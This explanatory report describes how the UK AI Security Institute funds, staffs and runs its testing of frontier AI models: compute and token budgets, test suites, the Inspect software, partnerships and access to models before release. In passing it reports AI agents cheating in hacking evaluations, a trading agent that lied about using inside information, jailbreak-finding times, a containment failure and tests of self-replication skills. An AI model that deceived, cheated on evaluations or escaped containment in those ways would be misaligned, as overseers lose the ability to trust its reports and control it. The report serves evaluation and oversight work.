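Researchers who want to make AI safer without working for an AI company no longer have to accept a civil servant's pay, because other employers can offer the same mission. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* announced that researchers from AISI's alignment team and people from Timaeus, another research group, founded a non-profit in 2026. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then gave it $160 million (about £119 million), according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is nearly two years of AISI's originally planned budget.

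AISI can still offer researchers some things that a charity would struggle to match, such as contact with ministers and intelligence agencies, and access to unreleased models from several rival companies. Irving wrote that AISI's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because AISI is an independent organisation full of talented people. Philanthropists can most easily hire away people whose work doesn't depend on being in government, which includes much of alignment research. Those who test models before release have more reason to stay, as long as the companies keep providing the models.

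Recruiting people by appealing to the institute's mission also affects who applies. People who accept a 90% pay cut to work on AI risk probably believed the risk was serious before they ran any tests. Their measurements can still be accurate, but this is a good reason to publish the methods so that less worried researchers can check them.

### Conflicts of interest

AISI tests models from companies that used to employ some of its staff and may employ them again. Leung came from OpenAI, and Irving had worked for both OpenAI and Google. A tester might be lenient with former colleagues or a future employer, or might still own shares in the company.

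Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. After he joined the government, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

For everyone else, the Taskforce promised in its first report that DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy would apply, along with the business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs that officials take after they leave. It did not explain how either would work for, say, an engineer who still held shares in a company whose model she was testing. But a long ban on working for AI companies after leaving AISI would put off many of the people it most wants, especially when it can offer them only two years' work.

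The best-known departures give little sign of a revolving door between AISI and AI companies. Krueger returned to academia, Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Irving left to start a non-profit. Less prominent researchers may have gone to AI companies unreported. There is also no evidence that AISI protects its staff's former employers, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's. But it keeps some of its results private, so outsiders cannot check whether those tests were lenient.

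An institute that refused to hire from AI companies would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would have very few people to choose from. In 2023 those companies employed many of the world's experts in frontier models.

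## Computing power for testing

When AISI tests a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the developer's machines do most of the computing. AISI's testers send text to the model remotely, the model replies, and the developer normally charges for the text. The institute also has priority access to some of Britain's largest supercomputers, but it had tested 16 models by November 2024, eight months before the biggest of those machines opened.

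### Which work needs a supercomputer

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so outsiders can only query the model. A tester can do this without a supercomputer, but needs money, a connection secure enough for sensitive questions, and ordinary servers to run whatever the model acts on, such as the simulated network in a hacking test.

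Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. AISI has tested several, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The largest ones don't fit on a single chip. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store them. A government can buy or rent the few well-equipped servers this requires. It could also pay a hosting company to run the model, but that company would then handle the test questions, which is awkward if they are classified.

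Research on how models learn, or on what happens inside them, can need far more computing power. AISI has studied whether removing dangerous data from protein models' training data makes them safer. It also works on "white box" methods, which examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Outsiders can't do this kind of research on models with closed weights, so they mostly use open-weight models or train their own.

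The computing power such research needs varies enormously. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an existing model with 32 billion weights, which means training it a little further, took about 80 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Training a smaller French model, with 7 billion weights, from scratch took 574,564 GPU-hours, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). A group of 24 chips could do the fine-tuning in under four hours but would need almost three years to train the French model, so a supercomputer is worth having for work on that scale.

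### From Downing Street to Bristol

The Frontier AI Taskforce began with borrowed computers. In September 2023 it reported that it was working with 10DS, the data science team in the prime minister's office, so that its researchers could start fine-tuning models and studying their internals immediately.

For everyday testing, AISI also uses commercial cloud services, which rent out servers by the hour. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by five AISI researchers and associates, provides the clearest evidence in its appendix. The team stored the software for many of its tests in a private Amazon registry and gave each attempt its own sandbox. Rented servers suit this work because a tester may want hundreds of sandboxes one week and hardly any the next.

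The supercomputer took longer. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, the first part of the AI Research Resource. The taskforce argued that industry researchers had long had much more computing power than those in universities and government. It also wanted to run large experiments on models' internals. Days later the government tripled its planned spending on the resource to £300 million, as UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* reported. That sum also covered a second machine, Dawn, in Cambridge.

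The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that in July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn offered early users only about 400 chips. Isambard-AI opened on 17 July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. The university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes about 5,448 NVIDIA chips housed in what looks like four large shipping containers joined together, with no building around them. At full capacity, Isambard-AI could train the French model in four and a half days.

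Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch, but the wider resource has been growing. In January DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) promised six times as much supercomputer capacity at Cambridge by the spring, and up to £250 million for cloud capacity. Researchers can apply for time on Zenith, a new Cambridge machine that is now part of the resource, according to the acknowledgements in *Placing the Control Plane* (2026).

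### What the £1.5 billion refers to

The AI Security Institute lists £1.5 billion of computing among its resources, but this is the value of shared machines, not money it can spend. The figure also covers Britain's "exascale" programme, for machines much larger than Isambard-AI. In April 2026 the government was still planning its new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, for which UKRI has up to £750 million, so the £1.5 billion almost certainly includes machines that nobody can use yet.

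Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. If every GPU ran nonstop for those five years, a GPU-hour would cost about £1.26. A tenth of the machine would be worth £6 million a year, equal to 9% of AISI's 2025–26 budget.

How much of it AISI uses is not clear. There are a few clues:

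- A slide from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists the institute among the bodies with a say in, or a share of, Isambard's capacity, more than a year before the full machine opened.
- A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament promised AISI "dedicated access" to public computing, which sounds firmer than priority in a queue.
- AISI has lent some of its access to outsiders. The researchers behind *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study from the group Geodesic Research, thank it for time on Isambard-AI and write that they could not have done the work without it.

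None of these gives AISI's share as a percentage. TechInformed's *isambard supercomputer drives real world use case* reported that Bristol's own researchers have about 5% of the machine. Under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, other users can apply for up to 1.4 million GPU-hours for a single project, about 3% of what the machine can supply in a year. AISI's share could plausibly be similar, but it could also be several times larger. The loan to Geodesic suggests that AISI had time to spare, at least for research it wanted done.

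The break-up of DSIT may complicate the arrangement. Computer Weekly reported that DSIT's successor is a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the supercomputers move to that department while AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, AISI will depend on another ministry for its priority in using them.

### What larger token budgets revealed

Computing use in tests of closed models is best measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent uses them quickly because it rereads its notes and earlier steps each time it acts. If that record is 100,000 tokens long, 500 further steps use 50 million tokens, even if the agent writes very little.

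AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested whether the usual token limits were too low. AISI let models released up to November 2025 use as many as 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. When a model's record of an attempt grew too long, a tool condensed the older parts so that the model could continue. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

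Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of between five and six percentage points for each of about four and a half doublings. At that rate, the next five or six points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five or six after that another 100 million.

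McFadyen and colleagues then ran six models, three versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five public benchmarks on subjects other than hacking: software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task. It could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain over the usual budget | Solved per attempt at the cap |
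|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 42% |
| TerminalBench (software) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 66% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Scored in points |

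More tokens don't help on every benchmark. They made almost no difference on HealthBench, perhaps because a model answering a medical question has nothing to check its answer against, whereas a hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. Telling models whether they were right inflated the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points with that help and 8.3 without it.

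The hacking results were the most worrying. McFadyen and colleagues added existing data from ten models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 71 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On the 32-step corporate attack, which AISI calls The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. No model finished that attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

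AISI also converted its results into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upper estimate should be treated with some caution because the longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours. But an official who saw only the lower estimate would not realise that these models could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled human well over a working day.

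A low-budget score is a fair guide to what someone with little money could do, but it understates what criminals or governments could achieve with a budget of millions of tokens.

### Why each generation costs more to test

Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so testers have to allow more tokens before scores level off. Easy tasks also stop being informative. By May 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on the longest of AISI's short hacking tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Testers can set longer tasks, but these use more tokens. AISI found that when a task would take a human ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A task that would take a human an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that would take a week can use billions.

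Comparing new models with older ones takes additional computing power. If AISI gives a new model 100 million tokens but gave its predecessor only 10 million, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the model. AISI has to retest the older model with the larger token budget, which it can do only while the developer still offers that model.

The price of a token has been falling, and newer models often need fewer tokens for hacking tasks that older ones could already solve, so an unchanged test should get cheaper. But AISI's tests get more expensive because it keeps looking for the point at which a model fails.

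### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

One way to save money is to stop repeating a test once the result is clear. AISI released a free tool for this, optstop, which works with Inspect, its testing software. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. After each batch of results, the program calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops when

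upper end of the range − lower end < chosen width.

The default range has a 97% probability of containing the true rate. With a chosen width of 0.05, testing continues until the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The program applies this rule to single tasks and to groups of tasks, so it can drop a task that a model always solves and keep repeating one with mixed results. It can also stop when the range is no longer narrowing.

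This would be dangerous when testing a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts, because that one success may be what the tester is looking for. So when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is and keeps testing for longer.

Pilditch tried the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 questions and ten repetitions. It would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%, and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings would be lower for a smaller test.

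AISI's hacking tests are much smaller, with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, or 355 runs in total. For a model that succeeds in about half of them, a standard calculation gives a range about 11 points wide after all 355, so the test would never reach the five-point target and only the rule about narrowing could stop it. The trial also used exam questions and writing tasks, not agents working for hours, and optstop reduces the number of attempts without shortening any of them. It will probably save AISI the most computing power on large sets of questions, which already needed less of it than AISI's other tests.

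### What one campaign costs

AISI's figures give a rough estimate of the cost of testing a closed model. In March 2026, attempts at its hacking tasks, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost just under $60. If that attempt used all 50 million tokens, the price was about $1.20 per million. That is low for a leading model, probably because developers give large discounts on text that a model has already read.

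Suppose AISI tests one new model five times on each of the 71 tasks, and then five times on each of two cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per range attempt.

| Part of the campaign | Attempts | At the average cost | At the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 hacking tasks | 355 | $3,550 | $21,300 |
| Two cyber ranges, at $120 an attempt | 10 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | 365 | $4,750 (about £3,500) | $22,500 (about £17,000) |

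Repeating the same tests on five older models would bring the total to between £21,000 and £100,000. These figures use early 2026 prices. If a new model cost five times as much per token, its part of the bill would be five times as large. The estimate leaves out servers and staff. A developer might waive the charge, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for some of Geodesic's work.

Even so, tokens are currently a small expense for AISI. The tokens for an average campaign cost about as much as employing one researcher on the maximum salary for six or seven working days, and staff spend much longer than that designing the tasks and reading the results. A government that already has the staff and the tests could easily afford the tokens.

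Testing costs may rise. If AISI replaced its 71 tasks with week-long ones that used a billion tokens per attempt, the 355 attempts for each model would cost $426,000 (about £317,000) at the same price per token. Testing ten models a year would then cost £3.2 million, about 5% of the £60 million that DSIT originally planned for 2026–27.

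## Building the tests and the software that runs them

Tokens cost AISI much less than writing the tests did. By November 2024 the writing had taken "thousands of hours", according to Ilott and Leung. Even 10,000 hours is about a year's work for six people, which most governments could afford. It is harder to find people who know what goes wrong when a beginner tries to grow a virus and can turn that knowledge into a question somebody else can mark.

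AISI calls its collections of tests "suites", because no single test is enough. They contain five main kinds.

| Kind of test | What happens | Who has to build or run it | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A model answers hundreds of questions | Scientists in the field | Whether the model has the knowledge |
| Agent task | A model uses software tools to finish a job alone | Programmers and security specialists | Whether it can do that job unaided |
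| Cyber range | A model attacks a simulated network | Network engineers and skilled hackers | Whether it can link many steps into one attack |
| Safeguard test | Testers try to get forbidden answers | People practised at breaking safeguards | How much effort an attacker needs |
| Uplift study | Volunteers attempt a task with or without a model | Experimental scientists, sometimes with a laboratory | Whether the model helps real people |

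### Question sets and written plans

Question sets are the quickest tests to run. AISI prefers open questions, which a model answers in 100 to 400 words. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that a model can pass a multiple-choice test by ruling out the wrong options, and that real users don't supply options. By 2025 AISI had private sets of more than 280 questions each for chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to guide someone through weeks of work.

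AISI's long-form tasks come closer to that. The model has to write a full set of laboratory instructions, which would take an expert several hours. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a task about making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. The grader scores each plan from 0 to 10, and a plan must meet every requirement of one level before it can reach the next. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail. Because a good plan with one gap can score low, the grader also gives separate points for each correct element.

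The grader is another AI model. It marks each plan ten times, and AISI takes the median. The grader rated 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of plans that the grader had passed, they lowered the marks of more than 70%, often because a plan didn't name the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant. Some of those plans may still have scored above 5, and the requirement to name the DNA may have been too strict. The check also couldn't show whether the grader had wrongly failed any plans, because the experts saw only plans that it had passed.

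### Agent tasks and cyber ranges

In an agent task, a model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions and helps it recover from errors. Many of AISI's hacking tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a short piece of text called the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't. Other agent tasks test skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks.

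The quality of the scaffold affects the score. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A government that copied AISI's tasks but used a poor scaffold would therefore underestimate what the same models can do.

A cyber range puts many such steps together on one network. Testers can give credit for each step, so a range is informative even when no model can finish it. One of AISI's ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. However, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported AISI's warning that its results don't show how models would perform against company networks with active defences.

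Ranges also become too easy as models improve. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that by May 2026 one model had completed both of the ranges it was using, which left little room to measure more capable models. By August AISI was comparing a new range with an old one. A government that pays for a test suite only once will have an outdated one within a few years.

### Safeguard tests

People who test safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model answer requests it should refuse. They especially want to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests. AISI (2024) scored compliance separately from correctness, which matters because a model may agree to help and then give useless advice.

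AISI also records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This measure is useful but rough, because it depends partly on what other people have published and on which expert does the test. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, and a different expert might have needed three hours or twenty for the second model.

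### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures whether a model helps people do something harmful that they couldn't do with a search engine. Other tests give only indirect evidence of this. Researchers give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet and a model, and set both the same task. The task has to be harmless but similar to the harmful one.

AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a live virus as non-experts who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would have been about 54%.

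Carrying out a plan is much harder. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) completed the workflow, against 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

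So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better at 16 of the 17 steps, though not by a statistically significant margin. The trial is a good reason not to infer success in the laboratory from good written answers, but I would not conclude from it that AI doesn't help. AISI says novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. But that may be because the more determined participants used it more.

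### One evaluation from start to finish

One of AISI's tests is a set of questions about biology experiments that have gone wrong. AISI's published methods describe how it takes a test like this from idea to report.

The work starts with a risk model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what obstacles they face. In this case, the person is a beginner who has found instructions but has nobody to ask when the experiment fails. A chatbot that can replace an experienced colleague removes that obstacle. In practice, AISI develops risk models and questions together, because early results show which routes to harm need closer study.

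Specialists then write the questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that these often read like exam questions, whereas a real beginner's question may rest on a mistaken idea of what went wrong. The answers shouldn't be easy to find online. Each question also needs guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or wrong, and it must ask for everything the guidance requires. If the guidance requires two of five possible causes, the question has to ask for two. People or AI models try the questions, and the specialists revise them, usually two or three times.

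To set a human baseline, AISI gives people the same questions. The experts in its 2024 tests had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Designing pay that encourages careful answers is difficult. When people earned a fee for each answer and a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on.

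Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models in 2025 scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%. The marking may partly explain the experts' low score. AISI tells its automatic grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive, so a good answer that isn't in the guidance gets no marks.

AISI does as much work as possible before it gets the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the team writes down its methods and drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis once the tests have been run.

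Once the model is available, the team looks for the prompts, settings and tools that bring out its best performance. It uses one part of the question set for this and keeps another part for the final score, because otherwise it might tune the model to the questions used for the final score. The model's answers vary, so AISI typically has it answer each question five times and averages the marks.

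Five answers to each of 280 questions make 1,400 answers. If an expert took five minutes over each, marking them would take about 117 hours per model. AISI therefore uses an automatic grader. When a model is much stronger than earlier ones or from an unfamiliar family, experts mark about 50 answers as a check, which at the same pace would take about four hours. AISI measures how well the two agree with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

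alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AISI typically gets between 0.75 and 0.90. The petunia task suggests that a grader can agree with experts fairly well overall and still give too high a score to the best answers, which matter most for safety.

Somebody also has to read the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A model that refuses to answer may not know the answer, or it may have knowledge that a jailbreak would release. Reading matters even more in agent tasks, where a model can complete the task in a way the designers never intended. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. It has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people analyse long transcripts.

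AISI then reports to the developer and shares its findings within government. A high score on a question set doesn't prove much on its own, so it leads to slower tests. Under the system AISI was piloting in 2024, automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, to several weeks of probing by specialists or an uplift study. If a quick test wrongly finds nothing worrying, nobody runs the slower ones, a problem AISI listed as an open scientific question.

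### Inspect

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, software that it developed itself and released free of charge in spring 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset, which contains the questions or tasks and usually the target answers
- a solver, which controls how the model attempts them, from a single prompt to an agent using tools in a sandbox
- a scorer, which marks the result by matching text or by asking another model to grade it

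Inspect also logs each attempt. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same questions on models from different companies, or try a better scaffold without rewriting the tasks.

In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, Hogarth explained the decision to give Inspect away by arguing that AI needed more coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software was one way to achieve it. The decision also benefits AISI. More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026, according to AISI, and other governments that use Inspect can repeat AISI's tests more easily.

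METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. AISI chose which users to quote, but Apollo's decision is better evidence than praise because switching took work. Other governments and some leading developers also use Inspect, and AISI helped CAISI adopt its sandboxing tools.

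Inspect Evals, a companion collection, started in November 2024 with dozens of ready-made tests and had more than 200 by June 2026, covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. A new testing body can use them on its first day to check that its systems work. They are less useful for finding dangerous abilities, because most are public benchmarks whose questions models may have seen in training. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Other governments therefore get the software free but still have to write the most sensitive tests themselves or negotiate for access to them.

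### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect needs a good deal of other infrastructure around it. In June 2026 AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to that infrastructure with links to code where AISI has released it. The guide has five parts:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework.
- Isolate is about matching containment to the danger of the test.
- Connect describes a layer between researchers and the companies' models, which lets an organisation audit their use and control costs.
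- Run covers the researcher's working platform, including data and computing.
- Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

The Playbook should save another government a lot of engineering, because it describes what AISI spent two years building. AISI suggests that organisations could use it for "building their own AISI", which is optimistic because they would also need specialists and companies willing to share unreleased models. The part on isolation probably needs the most caution, given the containment failure that AISI reported two months later.

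### Buying help and building in-house

In 2023 the Taskforce had too few people to write all its own tests, so it turned to outside organisations. By the end of October it had 11 partners.

| Partner | What it supplied or agreed to work on |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Tests of whether AI agents can act alone, including a demonstration of an email scam |
| Redwood Research | An experiment in which a weaker model checked a stronger one's code |
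| RAND | Help in assessing risks just beyond the current frontier |
| Trail of Bits | A breakdown of cyber attacks into separate tasks, with expert judgements of models' performance |
| Faculty | Attempts to break models' safeguards |
| Advai and Gryphon Scientific | Research on AI's effect on human abilities in specialised fields, and on safeguards |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Two secondees to design tests of social effects |
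| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider research community |
| Apollo Research | A simulated trading agent that used inside information and often lied about it |
| OpenMined | Infrastructure for sharing research between governments and AI organisations |

Hiring these partners let the Taskforce show results at the Bletchley summit, but AISI acknowledged that the demonstrations there were not meant as robust evaluations. For instance, Trail of Bits' experts judged how models performed at each stage of an attack, but the study couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison with people working without a model.

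By February 2024 AISI had 22 partners and was already doing some testing itself. Its researchers had tested models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. No public list shows which contracts AISI later replaced with in-house work, but its later output suggests some of them. AISI now has its own red team for breaking safeguards, work that Faculty did in 2023. It also has its own hacking tasks and cyber ranges, where it once relied on Trail of Bits, and has written its own tests of whether models can copy themselves, which ARC Evals had more experience with in 2023.

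This order makes sense for a new institute. A contractor can produce a study before the institute has hired its own specialists, but a government that tests every major model needs to run and repair the same tests repeatedly. It also needs to keep the test questions secret, and some contractors, such as ARC Evals, had also worked for AI companies.

AISI still gets outside help when it needs specific expertise. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds, and in 2026 it worked with Irregular on the study of token budgets. Its policy in 2024 was to focus on risks where it or a partner had expertise.

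### National security partners

Some of AISI's most useful partners are other parts of the British government. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and defence science agencies "work closely" with AISI, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Government experts also comment on AISI's risk models, and AISI reports its test results to them.

People with access to intelligence contribute most when AISI chooses what to test. A biologist can write a hard question about growing bacteria but may not know which step has stopped people who tried to make a weapon. If a test covers only the easier steps, a model could score well and still be of little help to someone making a weapon. People who have seen the intelligence can identify the difficult step. They can also judge whether a harmless task, such as growing a safe organism, is similar enough to the dangerous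 one to stand in for it.

A government has less of an advantage in hacking, though it still knows more than security companies do about hostile states. Those companies deal with real attacks every day and can hire people who have legally carried out similar ones. In every field, the secrecy that makes these tests valuable also prevents outside scientists from checking whether AISI chose the right steps to test.

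## Access to models before release

AISI can write good tests on its own, but it needs the developer's agreement to run them on an unreleased model. Pre-deployment access lets outside testers use a model before the developer's customers can.

Some models never get a full release, which makes "before release" hard to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. For a model like this, whether the company includes AISI among the chosen users matters more than how early AISI gets access.

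### Time, version, safeguards and information

Two testers who both have "access" may be able to do very different work.

| What varies | Weak access | Strong access | What is public about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before release | A few days | Several weeks | No guaranteed minimum |
| Version | An unfinished model | The model customers will get | Anthropic has given access at several stages of development |
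| Safeguards | Always on | On for some tests, off for others | AISI runs some tests with certain filters off |
| Internal information | What any customer can read | Details of training and safeguards | Details of safeguards, but not of how companies train their top models |

AISI's automated tests alone took one to two weeks in 2024, so a developer that allows only one week may launch the model before anyone can follow up on a worrying result.

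Developers also keep adjusting their models until shortly before launch, so AISI may test a version that customers never use. Repeating the tests on the final version would address this, but that is when developers are most pressed for time.

Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models' hacking abilities with access to the open internet and "with some safety filters disabled". If other filters stay on, even these tests may understate what a model can do.

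In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that were not public. This is the best public evidence that developers have shared internal information with the institute. Anthropic said that testers had used versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and that it had told them about known weaknesses. OpenAI said it had switched off particular protections for AISI and let the institute see the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes both collaborations as voluntary.

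Such help lets AISI find flaws it might otherwise miss. However, a criminal gets no such help and may need much longer to break a safeguard than AISI does with inside information.

### From promises to working access

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and its access began with promises made in 2023. That June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit in November, a larger group of companies and governments agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and left the timing and depth of access to be decided later.

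In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to their newest models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to meet burdensome requirements in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

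Companies may have had good reasons for some of the delay. The institute had only 23 technical researchers that February, and a company could reasonably ask how long the tests would take and who would see the results before it handed over its most valuable product. But because the companies had promised access without setting a date, they could also delay without consequence.

Britain and the United States signed an agreement on AI testing the same month. The two governments promised to develop a common approach, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges. The agreement let the two institutes share results, but it gave neither a right to any company's models. About a year after its first promise to Sunak, Anthropic gave AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and AISI passed its findings to its American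 counterpart.

Later agreements put more of the relationship in writing. In December 2025, DSIT signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out the parties' "shared intent", and it is not legally binding, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. Seven months after the signing, the government announced that it would scrap the department.

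The part of the deal that concerns AISI is mostly about research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described its focus as "foundational security and safety research". Fortune (2025) listed three subjects:

- how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning steps it takes on the way to an answer
- the social and emotional effects of AI systems
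- the effects of AI on employment

AISI was already testing DeepMind's models, so the memorandum mainly added joint research. This research may still help AISI keep its access, because researchers who work together all year find it easier to arrange a test at short notice.

Microsoft followed in May 2026, when it announced agreements with both AISI and CAISI that included work to test its frontier models, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It said the agreement with AISI covered research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the partnership in much the same way. Neither announcement specifies how long before a release AISI would receive a model, or which version it would get.

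The American agreements announced the same day are more explicit. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and that they may provide models that have reduced or no safeguards. AISI may have equally good terms in private, but outsiders can't check them.

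### Which models AISI missed in 2026

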